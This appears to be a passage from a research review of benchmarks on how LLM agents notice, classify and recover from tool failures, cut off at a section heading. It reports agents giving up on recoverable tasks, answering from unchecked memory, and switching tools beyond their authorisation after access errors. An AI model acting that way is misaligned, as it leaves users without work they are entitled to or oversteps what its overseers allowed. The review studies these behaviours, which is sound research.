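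AgentChaos is a toolkit that injects faults into the replies an agent system gets from its own language model. Its developers report drops of up to 50 points and that architecture matters more than model choice. These results cover cases where the model is unreachable or its output arrives damaged, so they can't be pooled with tests in which a working model reads an error from a broken tool.

The newest model tested in any of the tool-fault benchmarks is GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the largest drops in success come from GPT-4o and the two gpt-oss models. The absolute success rates are probably out of date, but it is harder to guess whether the relative drops are too.

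### What a success rate leaves out

A drop in success does not show whether the agent noticed the failure. In Sigdel and Baral's timeout tasks, the simplest program solved 50 percent of the tasks with no recorded recoveries. Adding a repair routine raised the recovery rate to 50 percent, but the success rate did not change.

Records of the agent's next action help, but they need careful reading. Iannillo and colleagues looked at what followed each of 1,302 calls that MCP-Injector had tampered with:

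| Framework | Called another tool | Called the same tool again | Made no further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench loop | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

The MCP-Bench loop looks by far the most resourceful, but it plans a list of tools in each round, so its next call may go to a different tool only because that tool was next on the list. Some tampered calls also returned corrupted output without an error, and an agent that moved on after one of those may not have noticed a problem.

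Iannillo and colleagues read the 120B model's written reasoning in traces from the MCP-Bench loop. They found that the model typically attributed failures to its own arguments, then either changed them slightly and called the tool again or moved to a similar tool. It did not identify the fault as permanent in any of the traces they examined. In one run, it repeated the same failing call 12 times in a row. By the reasoning in the retry calculation above, 12 identical failures make it very unlikely that a thirteenth attempt would work.

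Scores are least informative about what the agent told the user, and the wrong answer can score well. In one faulty run, an agent told the user that it couldn't reach the search tool for nearby places and offered to try a different approach. The judge gave this honest failure 0 on every measure. In another run, an agent looking for upcoming AI conferences was denied access to its events tool, relied on memory, and scored 9.4. Iannillo and colleagues considered that answer accurate, but conference dates change, and the agent hadn't checked any of them.

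Agents sometimes answer from memory even when there are no faults. Iannillo and colleagues found that the judge rated the answer reasonably good but the tool use very poor in 27 of 450 runs with faults and 21 of 450 without. When they credited an answer only if the tool use was at least minimally appropriate, the loss from faults grew from 58 to 63 percent.

Even a strict check of the agent's actions can misjudge recovery. Froger and colleagues compare every change the agent makes with a reference list, and the number of calls to each tool must match. An agent that sends the same email twice therefore fails, as it should. But an agent also fails if it sends a message through the Messages app when the reference list has the Chats app. If the Chats tool had broken and the agent had reached the right person another way, it would get the same score as an agent that gave up.

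## Experiments on whether agents retry, wait or stop

To complete a task after a tool call fails, an agent has to notice the failure, classify it as transient or persistent, and choose an action that fits. A success rate doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. Suppose a search tool returns "Service temporarily unavailable". An agent that answers as if the search had worked has not noticed the failure. An agent that tells the user the tool no longer exists has misclassified it. An agent that calls the outage temporary but ends the task without retrying has classified the failure correctly but chosen a poor action.

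Noticing a failure is the easiest of these to measure, because it usually shows in the agent's next message. Classifying it is harder to measure, because an agent that always retries can score well if every failure is brief. An experiment needs both brief and lasting failures to show whether an agent tells them apart.

### Noticing a reported error

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing separately from what agents did next and how the task ended. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that simulates services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency as ordinary code. A typical task needs about seven tool calls. In each faulty trial, one call went wrong in one of four ways:

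- *Timeout:* the tool returned a timeout error.
- *Missing tool:* the harness reported that the tool was unavailable.
- *Renamed parameter:* the tool rejected the call because of an unknown argument.
- *Corrupted value:* the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, with no error.

Kraishan tested six models, one pair each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair has an *instruct* model, which answers directly, and a *reasoning* model, which first works through the problem in writing. Every model attempted every task twice under each fault and twice without one. The Claude pair also did a second round with a slightly different prompt, bringing the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 trials from the analysis because the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

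To judge whether the agent had noticed a fault, a separate language model read the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched Kraishan's hand-coding in 86 percent of 92 trials.

| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same tool three or more times in a row | Identical call three or more times in a row | Extra steps | Same end state as a fault-free run |
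|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | – | – | – | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 0.53 | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 1.47 | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 17.6% | 1.8% | 1.85 | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 22.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials across the three signalled failures (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter), compared with 58.8 percent for corrupted values. The rates for the three failures were within half a percentage point of each other, although each failure suggests a different response: retrying after the timeout, using another tool or reporting the problem when the tool is missing, and changing the argument name when the parameter has been renamed. The 91.3 percent therefore measures only whether agents noticed the failure, and a model could reach it by commenting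 on every error and then doing the same thing each time.

The figure could be too high or too low. The judge also recorded a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had succeeded, so agents might have made some of their comments even without an error. An agent that noticed an error and retried without mentioning it also counts as a miss.

### What agents did after the error

Kraishan counts an agent as *replanning* if its first action after the fault uses a different tool or different arguments from the failed call. The instruct models replanned in 66 to 75 percent of trials with a fault, and the reasoning models in 75 to 93 percent.

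A higher replanning rate is not necessarily better, because the sensible response to a search timeout is to send the same search again, which counts as a failure to replan. After a tool disappears, the agent needs to change something. Kraishan's replanning rates combine all four faults, so they can't show whether agents changed course when they should have. They also include corrupted values, where the call appears to have worked and the agent would normally go on to a different call.

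The same problem affects the comparison between reasoning and instruct models. Over 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often. Their recovery was no better (a difference of −2.4 points, 95 percent confidence interval −9.3 to +4.5). Qwen3 has by far the largest gaps, 16.6 points for noticing and 17.8 for replanning, and is the only family with a clear difference in replanning. A reasoning model might also comment on the error only while thinking, which the judge would probably miss.

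Agents often called the same tool repeatedly, but they seldom got stuck in a loop. After a timeout, they called one tool at least three times in a row in 21.4 percent of trials, but made three identical calls in a row in only 1.1 percent. Repeated use of one tool was most common after corrupted values, at 22.2 percent, although these gave agents no error to react to. Some of this repetition may be ordinary work, since a task can require several calls to one tool, such as moving three files. Kraishan gives no rate for fault-free trials to compare with.

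Agents made few identical calls, but this does not show that they know when to stop retrying, because each fault occurred only once. Kraishan states that later calls behaved normally, so an agent that repeated a timed-out call got its result on the second attempt and had no reason to make a third.

After a timeout, agents took about half an extra step on average, and a single retry adds one step, which suggests that many agents retried once or not at all. The average may be too low, because Kraishan stopped trials after 15 tool calls and 27 percent of trials reached that limit. The renamed parameter added the most steps, perhaps because the error misleadingly implied that the old argument name no longer worked. If later calls did behave normally, repeating the original call would have succeeded.

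### Reading the recovery rates

Kraishan counted a trial as a recovery only if every field in the final state of the simulated services matched the state that the same model had reached on the same task without a fault. After a timeout, 59.6 percent of trials matched, so agents appear to have failed to recover about four times out of ten.

Two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3 percent of the time, because a model's output varies from run to run. The timeout lowered the match rate by 3.7 points, too little to distinguish from that ordinary variation. Without the second fault-free run, Kraishan would have attributed differences that occur anyway to the timeout. The match rate between fault-free runs ranged from 84.4 percent for the Claude instruct model to 41.7 percent for three of the others.

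Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9 percent. It is unclear how much of that drop agents could have avoided, because Kraishan states that later calls behaved normally but also describes the missing tool as the one fault that no retry could undo. If the tool stayed missing, some tasks may have had no other route to the same end state. On those tasks, an agent that stopped and told the user would score no better than one that carried on regardless. An agent that found a fallback could also fail the comparison if the fallback left slightly different records.

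Agents that noticed a fault were at most modestly more likely to recover from it. Within each type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had treated the result as a problem. This link was weaker and no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models. In the extra round with the Claude pair, adding an instruction to check every tool result did not change how often the agents noticed faults or recovered from them.

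### The same error from a short outage and a lasting one

*Knowing When to Stop* comes closer to measuring classification. It uses ImpasseBench, a benchmark that gives coding agents bugs to repair and then breaks part of the environment. The agents run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated space. In one condition, the sandbox rejects two calls with a connection error and then recovers. In another, the connection error continues for the rest of the run. The first two errors look the same in both conditions, so the agent should retry at first, then stop and report the failures if they continue.

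Eight models attempted 102 tasks in each condition, with a budget of 80 steps. In the short-outage condition, 91.8 percent of runs met the benchmark's rule for that condition, which requires the model to finish with a changed program and say whether its tests passed. The repaired code passed held-out tests in 60.0 percent of runs, compared with 60.8 percent when nothing was broken. A Git command that failed once also did no measurable harm.

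When the outage lasted, some of the same models hardly ever stopped. The benchmark treats three connection errors in a row as sufficient evidence of a lasting outage, and these are the average numbers of calls that each model made after that point:

| Model | Further calls per run | Share that exactly repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 8.5 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 9.2 | 0.7% |
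| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.5 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.0 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 | 73.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.6 | 79.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0 | 5.9% |

Kimi and Haiku both used nearly the whole budget. About 56 of Kimi's 71 further calls per run were exact copies of earlier ones. Haiku sent only about four copies, but it also sent some 70 different requests to a sandbox that was no longer working. Counting identical calls would therefore miss most of Haiku's futile retries, though it would catch Kimi's.

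The pattern also holds for the other lasting faults in ImpasseBench, such as read-only files and packages that the agent can't install. Across all six of these faults, 98.6 percent of runs produced sufficient evidence of the problem, after an average of about 7.5 steps. The agents then made about 39 more calls, and 33.5 percent of runs used the full 80 steps. That share was 90 percent for Haiku and 87 percent for Kimi, but zero for both GPT-5.6 models. With temporary faults, only 1.5 percent of runs ended because the agent reached a limit.

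Programming skill doesn't explain which models stop trying when a tool fault persists. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 68 percent of the repair tasks that had no tool fault, but it used all its steps in about 40 percent of the runs with a lasting fault. Qwen3-Coder 30B completed 43 percent of the fault-free tasks and almost never ran out of steps.

*Knowing When to Stop* interprets the long runs as a gap between evidence and action, which attributes the problem to the choice of action. The data fit a classification failure equally well, in which the model has the errors in its context but doesn't conclude that the fault is permanent. "Sufficient evidence" means only that the relevant errors had appeared in the tool output. Some of the later calls may also have been reasonable. An agent can try a few permitted repairs when a file is read-only, but it has almost nothing to try when the sandbox is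 dead.

Other work reports the same kind of persistence but doesn't measure it against short outages. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, includes a run in which a model kept calling the later tools in its plan after a permanent error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a call that has just returned an error, and includes a prompt that forbids repeating a failed call unchanged. That rule suits some errors in the study, such as a nonexistent contact or a missing argument, but it would also prevent a model from retrying a search that timed out, which is the sensible response.

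### Rate limits

Classifying a rate limit as "transient" is not specific enough, because the right response depends on the length of the wait. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that, for limits imposed by the service that hosts the model, the harness wait and retry if the stated time is a minute or less, switch or stop if it is longer, and never retry if the user's plan has run out. Two of these cases can return the same status code, 429, so a model given only the code can't choose between them.

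Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested what agents do when they hit a limit. They replayed BFCL tasks up to a chosen call, rejected that call, and let the agent continue. They ran their 24 rate-limit scenarios on five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, with three attempts per model for each version of the error message. The agents had no clock or tool for waiting. The simulation didn't enforce a wait, so an immediate retry would have worked.

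Few agents retried after a rate-limit error. When the error message mentioned only the rate limit, agents completed the request in 5 percent of trials. When it also included "Wait before retrying.", a phrase from GitHub's MCP server, they completed it in 6 percent and made an average of 0.37 further tool calls. GPT-6 Astra did best with that message, at 11 percent. With the uninformative message "Operation failed.", agents completed the request in 59 percent of trials.

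The models were far more willing to continue after an unexplained failure than after a rate limit, which is evidence that they can classify errors. Xu and Wu point out that, under HTTP, stopping is the suggested response to a 429 error. An agent with no way to wait can reasonably end its turn and let the user ask again in a minute. The test counts this as a failure because it checks the records when the turn ends.

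The agents' choice of action was less consistent. Recovery rose to 88 percent when the error message told them to wait a few seconds and named the call to repeat. But the agents still had no way to wait, so none of these trials shows an agent waiting as instructed. They could only retry immediately, which might well have failed under a real rate limit.

Li's LIMBO simulates six workplace services and injects faults into agents' requests. It could test whether agents retry, wait or stop, because it has a virtual clock and a tool that moves the clock forward by up to 900 seconds. Its faults include a rate-limit error (429) that states how long to wait, a temporary "service unavailable" error (503), and an outage in which the 503 persists. But Li's only separate result for these faults is that agents carried out an action twice in 0.4 percent of episodes, and that figure also includes episodes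 with another fault, a renamed field.

The low duplicate rate is almost no evidence of whether agents wait. The service never executed the rejected requests, so an agent would cause no duplicate whether it waited as instructed, retried too early or gave up at once. The rate is reassuring about repeated charges and messages, but it doesn't measure how well agents notice or classify errors.

In other benchmarks, the harness handles the waiting, so they don't test whether the model itself would wait. The harness in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) resends rate-limited requests up to eight times, with growing and partly random delays. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, retries a failed tool after 1, 2 and 4 seconds before it passes the error to the agent. Models can still retry too often. In the finance benchmark, conversations rarely exceeded the model's context window, but when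 they did, the usual cause was a model that kept trying the same tool without success.

### Giving up after a recoverable error

Some models give up after a temporary error. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of 47 tasks with more than 300 tools, calls this "strategic defeatism". The model politely explains why it can't complete the task, then stops without retrying or trying a fallback. Based on records of runs, the paper describes the behaviour as especially prominent in GPT-5. It attributes the behaviour to misclassification, because the model detected the error but treated it as permanent.

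The call counts in *ComplexMCP* are consistent with this. GPT-5.1 completed 19 percent of tasks and averaged 2.6 successful calls per task. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55 percent with 10.2 calls, and human volunteers completed 94 percent with 10.1. A model that wrongly believed it had finished would also make few calls, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether errors caused the early stops.

Agents in ImpasseBench rarely gave up early, but some did when they had a tool for handing the task to a human. Ten of 816 runs with that tool and the short sandbox outage ended in a handoff, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. In all ten, the agent left the code unchanged and failed the task, although the sandbox had recovered after two failed calls.

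Terra's decision to hand off may have depended on which tool returned the error. It handed off in nine of the 15 runs where the file editor failed first and in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. The agent's earlier actions determined which tool failed first, so this is only a correlation. All 14 runs in which Terra or Kimi carried on after an editor failure produced a patch, and eight of those patches passed the tests. In ten of the 14, the agent used the shell for the rest of the task.

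*Drift-Bench* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent could ask the user for clarification. When its first request found nothing, the agent gave up immediately without asking the user anything. Without that option, it moved on to the next part of the task and succeeded. This is only one example, but it also suggests that giving an agent an approved alternative to continuing can make it quicker to treat an obstacle as final.

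In the same set of runs, some agents may quit too early while others keep repeating themselves without progress. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents operated ServiceNow, a business software platform, from a command line, without injected faults. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of failed calls, so the agents generally got past individual errors. But failed tasks more often had almost no tool calls than successful ones, and slightly more often had over 30. That would fit a mixture of both mistakes, though causes other than tool errors could produce the same pattern.

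Even when a model has noticed a timeout, irrelevant details can affect whether it retries. Liu and colleagues gave models a list of possible actions and changed only the order. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first, mainly on two of the four tasks. Liu and colleagues make no claim about which choice was better, because the description of the status lookup was incomplete. The order of the options carries no information about the fault, so the models can't have made at least some of these choices by working out what had gone wrong.

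## Experiments on switching to another tool

If a tool stays broken, retrying won't help, but the agent may still be able to finish the task with another tool. When Kraishan removed a tool, only 39.9 percent of trials reached the expected end state, but some of the tasks may have been impossible without that tool. Three benchmarks rule this out by building tasks with known alternatives and then disabling one of them. ToolBench-X, the benchmark in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), and RetryRealistic also give agents a way around the fault.

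Agents do fairly well when they can swap one tool directly for another, but much worse when they have to search for a substitute or replace a whole series of steps.

### What a switch involves

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, asked agents questions such as which employees report to Shelley and what they earn. A function called `function_987` answers this in one call. It takes a manager's first name and returns the employees' ID numbers and salaries. Suppose the agent calls it and gets a message that the function is unavailable and that it should try a different one. Two other functions can produce the same answer together, but the agent has to do several things to use them:

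- *Conclude that the first tool is lost.* The message makes this easy here. A bare timeout would leave open whether to retry.
- *Find an equivalent.* No other single function does the job. The agent has to notice that `function_985` finds an employee's ID from a first name, and that `function_986` lists the people who report to a given manager ID.
- *Map the arguments.* The original function takes the text "Shelley", but `function_986` needs a list of manager IDs. The agent has to extract the ID from the first reply and put it in a list.
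- *Redo the steps that depended on the first tool.* Both routes return the same fields, so later steps can stay as they are. If the substitute returned monthly pay instead of annual pay, the agent would have to change every later calculation.
- *Judge whether the substitute is good enough.* Both routes read the same database, so the answer is identical and the user doesn't need a warning.

If the failed call was a write, switching also carries the risk of a duplicate effect described earlier.

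### Finding a backup among thousands of functions

Wang and colleagues created 4,450 functions from Spider, a collection of questions paired with database queries. They gave the functions meaningless names so models had to read the documentation. Each of the 830 test questions has at least two solutions that use different functions. The agent finds functions with a search tool and runs them by writing code. In the fault condition, the first correct function it tries fails every time. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the result of the original database query.

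| Model | Correct without a fault | Correct with the first function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers, even though the error message included an instruction to try another function. Larger versions of Qwen and Llama answered more questions but were no more resilient to the fault.

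Wang and colleagues traced most of the wrong answers to the search for functions. With the fault switched on, Gemini got 489 questions wrong. In 57 percent of these, the function it needed never appeared in its search results, and in another 26 percent the function appeared but Gemini never used it. However, Gemini got about 237 questions wrong without the fault, so roughly half of the 489 failures would probably have happened anyway.

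A second setup gives better evidence that the hard part of switching is finding the substitute. The prompt listed every function the agent needed, along with a varying number of irrelevant ones. With three functions listed, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy when one was disabled. With 81 listed, its accuracy with one disabled fell below 40 percent, close to its result with the search tool. The agent had to make the same kind of switch in both cases, but it had many more functions to choose from in the second.

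Backups that needed several calls were no harder overall than backups that needed one. Gemini succeeded with 43 percent of multi-call backups and 38 percent of single-call backups, and Llama 3.1 succeeded with 40 percent and 14.5 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the agent's first choice of function determines which backup is left, so the two groups contain different questions.

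Wang and colleagues also gave agents only irrelevant functions, which made the questions impossible to answer. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 often continued until it ran out of turns. All the models in this study date from 2024 or early 2025, and the main experiments didn't include reasoning models.

### Replacing one step or a whole chain

ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail*, tests newer models and varies how much of the plan the agent has to replace. It has 270 simulated tools for areas such as travel, finance, shopping and smart homes. To create a task, a language model connects several tools into a workflow, and software lists every valid route through it. A language model then writes the user's request. Another model tries to work out the required tools from the request alone, and the task stays in the benchmark only if those tools match the original workflow.

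The benchmark has 100 tasks at each of four levels:

- *No alternative:* five to seven steps in a line, with no substitute for any of them.
- *One replaceable step:* another tool, or a short series of tools, can do the same job.
- *A replaceable chain:* two different series of tools lead to the same result.
- *Several replaceable parts:* eight to twelve steps, at least two of which have alternatives, with six valid routes on average.

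Each task appears once without a fault and once with each of four faults. The tool either reports an error or returns corrupted data, either on the first call only or on every call. The temporary errors include 503 and 429 codes, and the lasting ones include removed tools and expired licences. If a step has alternative tools, only the one the agent picks first is faulty, so a working substitute always remains.

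An agent can pass under a lasting fault without finishing the task. If there is no alternative tool, it passes by stopping and reporting the failure, and fails if it goes on to call later tools. At the other levels it is supposed to switch, but one published example credits an agent that stopped after a tool kept returning corrupted data. An average over all four levels therefore counts both stopping and switching as passes.

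The table shows each level separately, with averages calculated from the published figures for seven of the nine models. It leaves out GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose results changed much more with the prompt. Among runs that encountered the fault, "recovery" is the share in which the agent retried, switched or stopped as the task required, even if it later failed for another reason. The last column shows results with a prompt that included a warning that tools might fail, a note that different combinations of tools might work, and an instruction to stop if nothing did.

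| Level | Success without a fault | Recovery from a temporary error | Recovery from a lasting error | Recovery from a lasting error, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 73% | 70% | 11% | 29% |
| One replaceable step | 59% | 68% | 55% | 61% |
| A replaceable chain | 59% | 81% | 25% | 27% |
| Several replaceable parts | 41% | 61% | 22% | 24% |

The most useful comparison is between the two middle levels, which are equally hard without a fault. Agents recovered from temporary errors more often when the task had a replaceable chain than when it had a replaceable step. But after a lasting error, they recovered 55 percent of the time with a replaceable step and only 25 percent with a replaceable chain. This suggests that agents struggle to replace the chain, rather than to notice the error or complete a task of that length. An agent partway through one chain may have to discard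 its earlier results and start again with tools that need different inputs.

Wang and colleagues found no such penalty for longer backups. But their questions took at most three steps, and their error message included a suggestion to try another function, while a typical ToolMaze error message contains only a notice that the tool no longer exists.

The published examples in *When Tools Fail* include two opposite mistakes. In a weather-alert task, an agent kept using the failed tool and never switched to the other tool chain. In a finance task, an agent gave up without trying the second source of price quotes. It is unclear which is more common. The benchmark's recovery cost is meant to measure wasted calls, but every failed run gets the maximum value, whether the agent called a failed tool 20 times or quit immediately.

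The warning in the prompt mainly helped agents stop. It raised recovery by 18 points where stopping was the right response, but by only 2 to 5 points where a substitute was available. Gemini's success on tasks with no alternative rose from 9 to 60 percent. In the extreme case of GPT-5.5, recovery from lasting errors rose from about 19 to 86 percent on tasks with no alternative, but fell from 11 to 5 percent on tasks with a replaceable chain. The simplest explanation is that the instruction to stop when nothing works also made the model stop when an alternative would have worked.

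Agents had more trouble recovering from corrupted data than from reported errors, because an agent that doesn't notice a problem has no reason to switch tools. With the warning, average recovery across all nine models was 81 percent for temporary reported errors and 38 percent for lasting ones. For corrupted data, it was 28 percent for temporary faults and 18 percent for lasting ones.

*When Tools Fail* also reports that recovery improves more slowly with model size than fault-free success does. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in fault-free success but only 4.9 points in recovery. These models come from different developers and differ in more than size. The recovery figure also averages over all the faults, including the corrupted data that most models missed, so it is a poor measure of how well models switch tools.

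*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes and fixes a problem with ToolMaze's harness. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model could then act as if the other calls had also run. If this affected the original results, it could have lowered scores both with and without faults, so the differences between conditions are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

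### Deciding whether to retry, switch or stop

An agent in real use doesn't know in advance whether a substitute exists. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, designed a test around this uncertainty by adding faults to existing sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks. Each episode belongs to one of three types:

- *Retry:* the original route remains usable, although individual calls may fail.
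- *Switch:* the software blocks one of several equivalent routes for the whole episode.
- *No path:* the software blocks every route, so the agent should hand the task to a human.

Calls to tools that aren't blocked also have a 40 percent chance of a random fault, with at most five such faults per episode. About a third of these faults corrupt the data without returning an error. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of how often real services fail.

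Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten groups of tasks, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The losses varied widely between models. On one set of retail tasks, MiniMax-M2.5's success rate fell from 64.9 to 56.1 percent, while that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 56.1 to 15.8 percent. On the function-calling tasks, GLM-4.7's success rate fell from 77.5 to 38.5 percent.

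Although the design separates the decisions to retry, switch and stop, the published pass rates don't show how often agents switched successfully, because they combine retry and switch episodes and include the corrupted data. Chen and colleagues used the no-path episodes only for training, since the original benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing switching when they added five alternative tools to the retail tasks, including one that finds a product by name instead of by ID number. On 402 tasks, the extra tools raised Qwen3-4B's success rate under faults from 20.1 to 31.9 percent, compared with 64.3 percent when nothing failed. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the same model improved only from 23.2 to 26.4 percent. Having more alternatives seems to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

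Chen and colleagues also added text to the prompt that listed which tool could replace which, gave rules such as retrying at least once before switching, and included statistics on how often episodes had recovered from each error. This raised success on the 402 tasks from 20.1 to 36.9 percent without the extra tools, and from 31.9 to 43.6 percent with them.

Most of this gain seems to come from the list and the rules. In a separate comparison on the full set, they added 10.5 points without the statistics, while the statistics alone added 1.7. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that agents struggle to identify a substitute, although Chen and colleagues didn't test the list without the rules. Reinforcement learning on the three types of episode also raised success, to 26.4 percent without the extra tools and 38.8 percent with them, even with the block removed from the prompt.

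Two of Chen and colleagues' example runs show a bad decision and a good one. In the first, the untrained model looked up a customer by name, received a garbled reply, and immediately transferred the customer to a human without trying the lookup by email. In the second, an order lookup returned an error, and the trained model switched to a tool that lists all of a customer's orders. That tool returns only summaries, so the model used two more tools to get the missing details, then completed the exchange. The researchers caution that these runs are illustrations, not controlled comparisons.

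### When the substitute changes the answer

A degraded fallback is a substitute that is older, coarser or less complete than the original. The order summaries are a mild case, because the agent could fill in what was missing and the result was the same. ToolMaze and *Hell or High Water* use substitutes that are equivalent by design, so neither tests whether an agent can tell when a substitute isn't good enough.

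Some degraded fallbacks are clearly worth using. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) counts a degraded workflow as a fallback if it still moves the task forward. In one of its examples of a fallback, a hospital agent that can't register a patient in the usual way proposes taking the patient's name verbally and holding the registration data locally. Reassuring the patient about the wait doesn't count, and neither does handing the problem to a person, though a handoff may still be the right thing to do. The agent should report the workaround, because someone may have to enter the data into the main system later.

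Older data is riskier because the answer can look normal. Suppose a user asks how many euros they would get for $2,000. The live exchange-rate service is down, so the agent uses a table of yesterday's closing rates, finds 0.91 euros per dollar, and calculates €1,820. If the rate has since fallen to 0.895, the correct answer is €1,790.

The agent should tell the user which rate it used and why, for example, "About €1,820 at yesterday's closing rate. I couldn't get today's rate, so the amount may differ." Answering only "€1,820" would mislead the user, even though the agent took the rate from a real source and converted the amount correctly.

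Whether yesterday's rate is good enough depends on what the user wants it for, and for a holiday budget it is fine. But suppose the user has told the agent to exchange the money only if it would bring in at least €1,800. Yesterday's rate meets that condition but today's doesn't, so the agent should wait for the live service or ask the user.

Chen and colleagues prompt agents to check, after a switch, that the new data has every required field at the right level of detail. This would catch a missing price but not an old exchange rate, because a table of yesterday's rates has the same fields as today's. ToolMaze's prompts may discourage agents from disclosing a switch, since they call for short final answers without internal technical details. That instruction is harmless when both tools return the same data, but it is a bad one when the agent has used yesterday's rate.

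Some switches to another tool also exceed what the agent was authorised to do. ToolMaze can count these as successes, because its lasting errors include "Access Forbidden" and suspended accounts.

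## Experiments that change the error message

Xu and Wu's rate-limit tests showed that a developer can change how an agent responds to a failure just by rewording the error message. Other experiments vary what the message contains and where it appears in the conversation. Both make a large difference in some models, but no single presentation works best for all models. Extra detail seems to help mainly when the model can't find it elsewhere.

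### One failure, five presentations

Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (3B to 70B). They kept the failure the same and changed only how the model read about it. Suppose an agent asks a flight-status tool about flight KX204 and gets the error "503 Service Unavailable". The researchers could add two pieces of text:

- *A note* that restates the failure: "Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called flight_status with flight=KX204 and it failed with: 503 Service Unavailable".
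- *A guidance sentence* that depends on the kind of error. For a transient error, it is "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

For a fixable error, the guidance is to call again with the value that the error names. For an unrecoverable error, it is to tell the user what happened. The five presentations combine these pieces in different ways:

| Presentation | Failed call and error | Added text |
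|---|---|---|
| Original error | Kept | None |
| Guided error | Kept | Guidance at the end of the error |
| Note in the request | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the user's request |
| Follow-up note | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user message after the error |
| Note in a new message | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user message |

In the last three, software writes the note, but the model reads it in a place where the user's own words normally appear.

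The main measure was the model's next action. The tools only looked things up, so repeating a call was always safe. The models were set to always give the same output for the same input, so chance variation between runs can't explain a difference between two presentations.

### Guidance and placement

The first experiment used 60 scenarios, such as tracking a parcel or checking a menu, with all three kinds of error. Six models took part at first, and Woo and colleagues later added two 32B models. They compared the original error, the guided error, and the note in the request, which they tested with and without guidance. The table shows how often each model repeated the call after a transient error, which was the correct action:

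| Model | Original error | Guided error | Note in the request, no guidance | Note in the request, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 97% | 100% |
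| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |

With the original error, five of the first six models repeated the call in 0 to 37 percent of cases. Some models seem to have responded the same way to every error instead of classifying it. Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a transient error, corrected only 2 percent of fixable calls, and always stopped after an unrecoverable error. Stopping after every failure would give almost the same scores. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, called again correctly after 98 percent of transient and fixable errors but stopped after only 2 percent of unrecoverable ones.

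Guidance inside the error message helped some models far more than others. Qwen3-8B clearly used it, since its corrections of fixable calls rose from 2 to 100 percent. But when the guidance was to retry the same call, it did so only 8 percent of the time. Gemma 4 similarly corrected 100 percent of fixable calls but retried the same call only 23 percent of the time. These models seem to call a tool again after an error mainly when the new call is different.

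Moving the error into the user's request and deleting the failed call removed this reluctance, even without guidance. In the two smallest Qwen models, part of the effect was that they became more likely to call the tool in general. When the note gave no guidance, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after 30 percent of unrecoverable errors and Qwen3-8B after 60 percent, down from 100 percent for both. Adding guidance brought both back to 100 percent.

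The guidance specifies the correct action, so the near-perfect scores with guidance measure how reliably the models follow it, not whether they can diagnose a failure.

### Llama models that would not stop

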